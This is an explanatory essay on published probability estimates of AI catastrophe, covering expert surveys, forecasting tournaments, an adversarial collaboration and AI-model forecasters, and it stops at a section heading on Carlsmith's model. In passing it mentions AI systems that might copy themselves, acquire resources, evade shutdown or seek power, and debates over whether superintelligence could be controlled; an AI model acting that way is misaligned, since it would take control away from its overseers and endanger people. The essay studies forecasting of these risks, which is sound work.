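# How useful are probability estimates of AI catastrophe that differ by orders of magnitude?

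## What the published estimates say and what they measure

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known researchers began to give their numbers in public. Those numbers range from far below 1% to above 90%, and most come without a definition of the catastrophe or a time frame.

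A P(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (usually given as a percentage) that expresses how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. An insurer's probability of a house fire rests on counts of past fires. Nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes, so two well-informed people can hold very different numbers without either having made an arithmetic error. Events won't readily settle whose number was closer, either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made ordinary forecasting more accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The economics columnist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

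The estimates differ so widely that it helps to compare them by ratio. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart. (For any two probabilities p and q, the distance is the base-ten logarithm of p/q.) This distance doesn't always match how much a difference matters. For example, 50% and 95% are less than a third of an order of magnitude apart, though the chance of avoiding catastrophe is ten times higher at 50% than at 95%. One in a billion and one in a trillion are three orders of magnitude apart, but the difference would affect few decisions.

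### Three kinds of range

A spread is the distance between different people's estimates. The usual example comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which 1,321 researchers in the field estimated how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question had no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The full range was 0% to 100%. A minority of high answers pulls the mean to more than three times the median, so either 5% or 16% can fairly be reported as the researchers' estimate.

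An interval is the lower and upper probability that one person or group gives for the same event. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, gives an interval of 10% to 20% for human extinction from AI over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had complained that the number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He compared it to a car that you would not get into if you were told it had a 10% chance of overturning. It would therefore be a mistake to read his interval as an engineer's error bar.

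Output bounds are the lowest and highest results a risk model gives when its inputs vary over their allowed ranges. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps in sequence: someone builds a sufficiently capable system, its makers lose control of it, and nobody stops it afterwards. The modeller multiplies the probabilities of the three steps, each conditional on the steps before. If each probability can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the output ranges from 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) to 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Each input varies by a factor of five, but the output varies by a factor of 125, and there may be nobody who holds either extreme as an opinion.

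The spread of forecasters' best guesses differs from the interval each forecaster gives around their own guess, and readers who mix up the two will misjudge how much uncertainty there is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing group of experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. It found that uncertainty within each forecaster and disagreement between forecasters each made up about half of the total variation, so the experts' best guesses alone show only about half of the uncertainty.

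Disagreement between respondents and the uncertainty each one reports can move in opposite directions. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models and asked each for a best estimate and a 90% interval. The median best estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the researchers'. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models', but the upper ends of their intervals were higher. The agreement between models gives little reason for comfort or alarm. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are probably an average of what humans have written, shaped by the models' training.

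### The main estimates

Lists of P(doom) estimates usually put Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, at the bottom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the top. LeCun has not given an exact number, but he has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, which the lists record as "below 0.01%". Taken literally, the asteroid comparison would give something closer to one in a million this century, two orders of magnitude lower. Yudkowsky is listed at above 95%. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a condition that the lists leave out. The philosopher David Thorstad gave a lower estimate than LeCun's in 2021, 0.00002% for catastrophe by 2070, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a higher one than Yudkowsky's, above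 99.9%.

Some estimates between these get more attention because of the positions of the people who gave them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable", shortly after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford quotes Hinton as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton thought it would be silly to say 1%. He also said that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thought ten years or less was possible. A month later, his estimate of 10% to 20% was for the "coming decades".

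Organised surveys use more carefully defined questions. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected the ninth wave of forecasts from its expert panel, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters gave probabilities for a catastrophe of that size directly caused by AI. They also gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

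The other large expert study of 2026 is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues at the University of Queensland and MIT. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating the severity of risks within their own expertise. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a business-as-usual future without new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

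Two smaller sources supplement these. One is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project described by Harford that includes Tetlock and uses AI systems to do the forecasting. The other is a set of estimates from 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. They gave their estimates before the meeting and let the organisers publish them. People who think the danger is negligible seldom go to such a meeting, so the attendees' median reflects the views of people who are worried and is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

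| Who | When | Probability | By when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2024 lists | below 0.01% (converted from a remark) | no date | AI wipes out humanity |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2024 lists | above 95% | no date | AI wipes out humanity |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | no date | things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | about a decade, from the context | AI kills everyone |
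| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10% to 20% | coming decades | human extinction |
| AI researchers, median of 1,321 | 2023 | 5% | no date | extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Summit attendees, median of 59 | February 2026 | 25% | 2100 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause |
| Expert panel, median, no assumption about progress | May–June 2026 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years |
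| The same panel, slow progress | May–June 2026 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | the same |
| The same panel, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | 1% / 5% / 10% | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | the same |
| The same panel, smaller event | May–June 2026 | 62% | 2050 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Delphi experts, means | late 2025 | at least 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | late 2030 | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
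| AI forecasters | autumn 2026 | below 0.5% / below 5% | 2030 / 2050 | AI kills about 10% of the world's population |

### Different questions, and the same question

The two expert studies of 2026 seem hard to reconcile because their estimates differ by a factor of about 70. In one, the median panellist gives a 0.3% probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030. In the other, a Delphi study, experts give a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone, over nearly the same period.

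Most of the gap between Saeri and colleagues' estimates and those of earlier forecasting tournaments comes from the definition of "catastrophic". A million deaths is a much lower threshold than 800 million, and they give this as a reason their numbers are so much higher. The financial threshold may matter more, though. An outcome also counts as catastrophic if it costs more than $100 billion, and a bad cyberattack or an AI-driven market crash could conceivably do that without killing anybody. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm that experts could consider, including privacy, democratic norms and toxic content. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, describes the result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in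 losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Any one of these would count, so the 10% is not an estimate for a million deaths alone.

The Delphi paper acknowledges that the 10% line is imprecise. Experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, they may have pictured different routes to it, and a small change in the wording of the severity scale could move individual risks above or below 10%. The figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise, as they did in the 2023 survey, whereas the panel's figures are medians. The paper's margin of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% describes how far the average might move with another sample of experts, so it is neither a spread nor an interval in the sense used above. The 18 risks also can't be added together, because the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of them turns catastrophic, and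 the risks probably rise and fall together.

Another Wave 9 question allows a fairer comparison. It asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031. This is rough, since the product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' individual probabilities for 2031, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Still, 15% is within the range of 10% to 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave for those 18 risks, so the two groups may not disagree very much about the next five years. The panellists' own answers for 2050 differ by a factor of about 30, from 62% for the smaller event to 2% for the global catastrophe, when only the outcome changes.

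Definitions also complicate the estimates of people who worry about extinction. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it spent eight weeks on the question of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers wanted a broad definition of catastrophe, but they could find no workable test for an "unrecoverable dystopia", so they settled on extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Some researchers expect an AI takeover to leave many humans alive and the economy growing fast, so they could have a high P(doom) and still give a low answer to the project's question.

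The choice of date affects an estimate somewhat less than the choice of outcome. For the same outcome, the panel's median estimate rises from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100, a factor of about 17. Most of the individual estimates in the table give no date, so they could refer to any year in that range.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert's probability was about twelve times higher for 2030, and five times higher for 2050 and 2100, under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. The experts' estimates with no assumed pace were closer to the slow figures, so a reader who thinks rapid progress is likelier than the panel did in June 2026 has reason to shift towards the rapid figures of 1% for 2030, 5% for 2050 and 10% for 2100. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether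 a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules.

Different expectations about the pace of AI progress cannot fully explain why the estimates differ. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools. People in the "replacement" school expect AI to take over much of human work without overturning civilisation, and they generally expect slower progress. People in the "dominance" and "extinction" schools both expect superintelligence soon, but they disagree about control. Those in the dominance school think whoever builds it first will be able to direct it and so overpower everyone else, while those in the extinction school think nobody will be able to direct it. Two people could therefore agree on every date in a forecast of AI capabilities and still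 disagree widely about whether anyone could control superintelligence.

In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant said 20% and the median sceptic 0.12%, given the same question, definition and deadline. These estimates differ by a factor of about 170, or a little over two orders of magnitude. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so this is not the gap to expect between two experts chosen at random. The ratio was also smaller for a less extreme outcome. On a check question about whether more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%.

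Estimates also differ widely within each camp. The 2023 researchers all answered the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, 88 superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Much of that ratio comes from differences between tiny numbers, where people may add a few extra zeros for little more than emphasis. The spread among the tournament's 29 AI experts matters more for decisions. Apart from two very low answers, their estimates fell fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

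### Percentages and odds

Survey results from the tournament cast particular doubt on the low numbers. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who wrote the tournament report, also surveyed 912 American college graduates. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which is between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead. They showed participants ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

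For AI, the estimate drops by a factor of 600,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude, when people answer in odds instead of percentages. That is much larger than the gap between LeCun and Yudkowsky on the usual lists, and it could happen without anyone changing their view of AI. People mostly see percentages in elections and weather reports, where the interesting values lie between 5 and 95, and they see odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

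However, the researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the survey cannot show which change lowered the answers. A list with several very rare events might lower answers even if people replied in percentages. A better test would vary the two separately, for instance by giving one group the lightning and president figures as percentages and another group odds with only everyday examples, such as dice and shared birthdays.

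It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond the public. Superforecasters have practice with small probabilities, and most AI experts already had an opinion about extinction, so both groups' estimates would probably move less. The follow-up did not include the experts, but even a shift of two orders of magnitude, rather than six, would reduce their 3% to 0.03%. The tournament's background material on AI risk provided another kind of anchor. It listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%.

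## Whether debate and track records narrow the disagreement

The wording of a question can move an estimate by orders of magnitude, but presumably some of the spread exists because people know different things and find different arguments convincing. Debate should reduce that part of the disagreement, as should track records that show whose judgement is better. Researchers have tried both since 2022, and so far neither has narrowed the spread much.

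### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risks in general. The organisers knew that an ordinary forecasting contest would suit the subject badly. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

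Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and one of the organisers, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts in private and wrote down the reasons for them.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone revised their forecasts.
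3. The organisers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Every participant forecast the existential risks and also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

Participants could earn money by persuading people. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash. For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that rewards people for reporting what they actually believe. (One such rule charges a forecaster the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes the probability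 is q but reports p expects to pay q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.)

A small payment in 2100 would give forecasters little incentive, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, earning more for closer predictions. The hope is that the best way to predict the answers of a careful group is to work out the answer yourself. Karger and his colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon afterwards. People paid for predicting superforecasters did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. It is unclear whether this result carries over to questions about human extinction by 2100. The medians usually quoted from the tournament are also of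 the participants' own beliefs, which the scoring did not reward.

The final medians come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the first-stage medians come from Karger in the interview. Extinction here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI risk by 2100, medians | Superforecasters | AI experts |
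|---|---|---|
| Extinction, first stage | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction, final | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction, final, best fifth at predicting others | 0.088% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe, final | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, final, best fifth at predicting others | 1.82% | 3% |

Forecasters disagreed much more than these medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the spread of all participants' forecasts as a risk per year. When those annual risks are converted to the whole period from 2023 to 2100, the median forecast for extinction by AI is 1%, and the middle 90% of forecasts run from about one in a million to 37%. These figures exclude seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the same tournament),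 the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million and their highest answer was 10%.

Between the first stage and the last, the experts' median for extinction halved. This cut the gap between the groups from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, though the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he would not put much weight on the change. News during those months might have caused it, and it was statistically significant under a test that assumes participants' forecasts were independent, which they were not. The superforecasters' median also fell, away from the experts' number, which is odd if the two groups were persuading each other.

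Dropout also complicates the comparison. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts left before the end, against 19% of the superforecasters. Karger doubts that those who left would have changed their estimates much. The institute concluded that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' forecasts, gives only weak support for the lower estimates. The participants who scored best did give lower probabilities of extinction. The top fifth of AI experts (only five people) had a median of 0.24%, below the median of the superforecasters as a whole. This is a reason to prefer the low numbers if people who are better at predicting forecasts are also better at predicting extinction. However, Hadshar notes that the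 two groups predicted experts equally well, and that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Participants can also score well by luck. Those who assume that other people think roughly as they do will score well if their own number happens to be near the group's median. Because the superforecasters' median was low, this would help participants who gave low estimates.

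The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts might be out of date. Scott Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and that they mostly kept their estimates. Over about the same period, users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%, so some forecasters did respond to the news. Alexander lowered his own estimate of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the results, though he admitted that the tournament could justify at most 10%.

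### Eight weeks on one question

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained afterwards that the tournament had spread people's attention over 59 questions when he wanted to concentrate on a few core disagreements. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, which covered only AI, partly addressed such complaints. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were domain experts, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31, including time on video calls.

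At the start of a Forecasting Research Institute study, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The institute found that both groups could summarise each other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the gap remained.

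Participants spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and how a yes or a no would change their view. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If that happened, the sceptics expected their estimate of the risk to rise from 0.1% to about 1%.

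The sceptics thought a yes was only about 1% likely. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, so a no would lower the sceptics' estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09%. They therefore saw a 99% chance that they would learn almost nothing from the question. A no would lower the concerned group's estimate more, because it would mean years of progress had passed without the feared abilities appearing.

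The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions could be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%. The two groups also mostly cared about different questions. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics cared most about whether new lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would actually seek power in harmful ways. Much of the public argument is about AI's near-term economic effects and its scores on capability tests, but these would do little to change either group's view. Learning that their peers had changed their minds would shift both groups' views.

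The 5% may understate how much people could learn by 2030. Participants considered one question at a time because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Several answers pointing the same way might change people's views much more than any single answer. People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to news. Karger said he had seen no good data on that.

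The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers lengthened the period to 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include large falls in population or human wellbeing. The concerned group's median was then 40% and the sceptical group's was 30%. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a concerned median of 2045 and a sceptical median of 2450.

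The sides probably disagree partly about timing, but the organisers changed the period and the outcome together, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered more. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times the 0.12% they gave for the narrower outcome. So they must expect most of the danger to come late, or most of the bad outcomes to stop short of extinction or collapse, or both. Either way, the agreement is of limited use to a government deciding what to do this decade, because a danger around 2450 is much less urgent than one around 2045.

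A survey of the 2022 tournament's participants is a little easier to interpret, because it covered only extinction and changed one assumption at a time. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and the AI experts' was 2%, about nine times as high. When respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour) would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold difference. When the deadline for extinction was also moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a little over a twofold difference. Only about 20 experts answered, but the results again suggest that a good part of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will arrive and how long its effects will take.

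### Whose forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of these questions were about AI progress. Three concerned tests of language models (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for knowledge across many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts), and the fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

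| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Taken alone, the Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). All four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives a factor of about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence for the experts' view.

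Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

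All the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates were close to zero, so the results support neither the low estimates nor the high ones. It may be too early to tell, and some critics doubt that anyone can measure skill at forecasting rare events. Given the superforecasters' errors about AI, a reader may reasonably trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve, but that does not make the experts right about extinction. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. The superforecasters might go higher if AGI arrived decades before 2070.

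The tournament's forecasts for the largest AI training run also seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The superforecasters expected the run to cost $35 million by 2024, and the domain experts expected about $65 million. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten reported a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. A year later, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected both forecasts to prove too low, the superforecasters' by more. Such results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but they are weak evidence about whether fast progress ends in disaster.

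### Asking AI systems instead

AI forecasters might seem an attractive alternative when people can't agree, and they have recently become good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median answer of four leading models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

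On September 10, 2026, the models' median probability that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts are rerun weekly, which is presumably why Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). A few months earlier, the institute's human panel had given 2% for a similar question. On the assumption that AI abilities would reach the 75th percentile of each model's own six-month forecast, the estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

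The lowest and highest model estimates differ by a factor of five, which is small for this subject. The middle 90% of the 241 models in Kauk's study were even closer together, around a median of 10%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the human researchers who had answered the same question. Such close agreement would be impressive if it came from 241 people who had studied the matter separately.

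The models' estimates are not independent. The models were trained on much of the same text, including the published surveys, so their errors are likely to be similar. Suppose that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ and are equally large on average. Then n models provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are equivalent to about two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1, to about ten. Nobody knows the correlation for this question. The narrow spread would not reveal a shared error either, because if the published estimates are all too high or all too low, models that repeat them will be wrong in the same direction, and their estimates will be just as close together.

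Some of Kauk's results don't look like models simply copying published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% at the top. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates but raised the upper end of their intervals. The higher estimates from better models may reflect information about what AI can do, or just that these models have absorbed more of the literature. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave the published estimates out of the training data.

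The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a similar problem. According to the report, each model chooses its own web searches and reads sources before answering, so it can look up what the experts said. The models evidently do more than repeat the human panel, since their figure for 2050 was three times as high as the panel's. But the four models come from only two companies and can all read the same pages, so their estimates are far from independent.

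### Why people do not converge

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain the low estimates of many machine-learning researchers, but it can't explain much of the gap between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The link could run either way, since reading about safety may make people worry, and people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

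Different starting assumptions explain more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the failure to converge puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, that is, people who revise their probabilities consistently as evidence comes in. It is less puzzling if they began far apart. In Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other does. A concerned participant at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and a sceptic at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which are 333 times lower. If both judge each new piece of evidence in exactly the same way, both sets of odds change by the same factor and the ratio of 333 never shrinks. Only evidence strong enough to push both towards zero or both towards one would make them agree in practice. (A consistent Bayesian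 should also treat other informed people's opinions as evidence, and by that standard both groups were stubborn.)

One of these starting assumptions concerns how fast the world changes. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that it usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The 2022 tournament had shown a similar split. Its AI experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar dates for the arrival of advanced AI, with medians of 2046 and 2060, but disagreed much more about how quickly it would transform the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

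The assumption may not be specific to AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile or an expectation that AI will make the other dangers worse. But the groups agreed where good historical data existed. Both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%.

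The concerned participants also gave weight to arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use in forecasting. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader thought this difference might result from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another replied that this doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them.

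But both sides make arguments with many steps. The concerned group's summary of its position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an even chance given the ones before, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such things, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Two people could therefore use the same number of steps and the same odds and still end up at opposite ends of the published range, depending on which outcome they assumed requires the steps. This choice may explain a large part of the disagreement, and a debate about any single step would not address it.

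Karger and colleagues favour a less charitable explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they expect no embarrassing feedback. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimates do suggest some bias. But people who honestly believe that AI's dangers will grow quickly from a low level would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run, because such growth adds little danger at first. Confirmation bias could just as easily keep a sceptic's estimate low.

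The adversarial collaboration may eventually help to separate these explanations. Most of its questions resolve by 2030, and its participants have already recorded how much each answer should change their estimates. If they don't revise their estimates as they said they would, confirmation-seeking will look like the better explanation. If they do, but only by a percentage point or so, the disagreement probably comes from starting assumptions that a few years of evidence cannot settle.

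## How models and averages turn many guesses into one number

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may find it easier to discuss the events that would lead to it. A risk model multiplies the probabilities of those events, and someone then has to combine different people's results into one figure. The choices made in each step can change the result by an order of magnitude, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

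### Carlsmith's six steps

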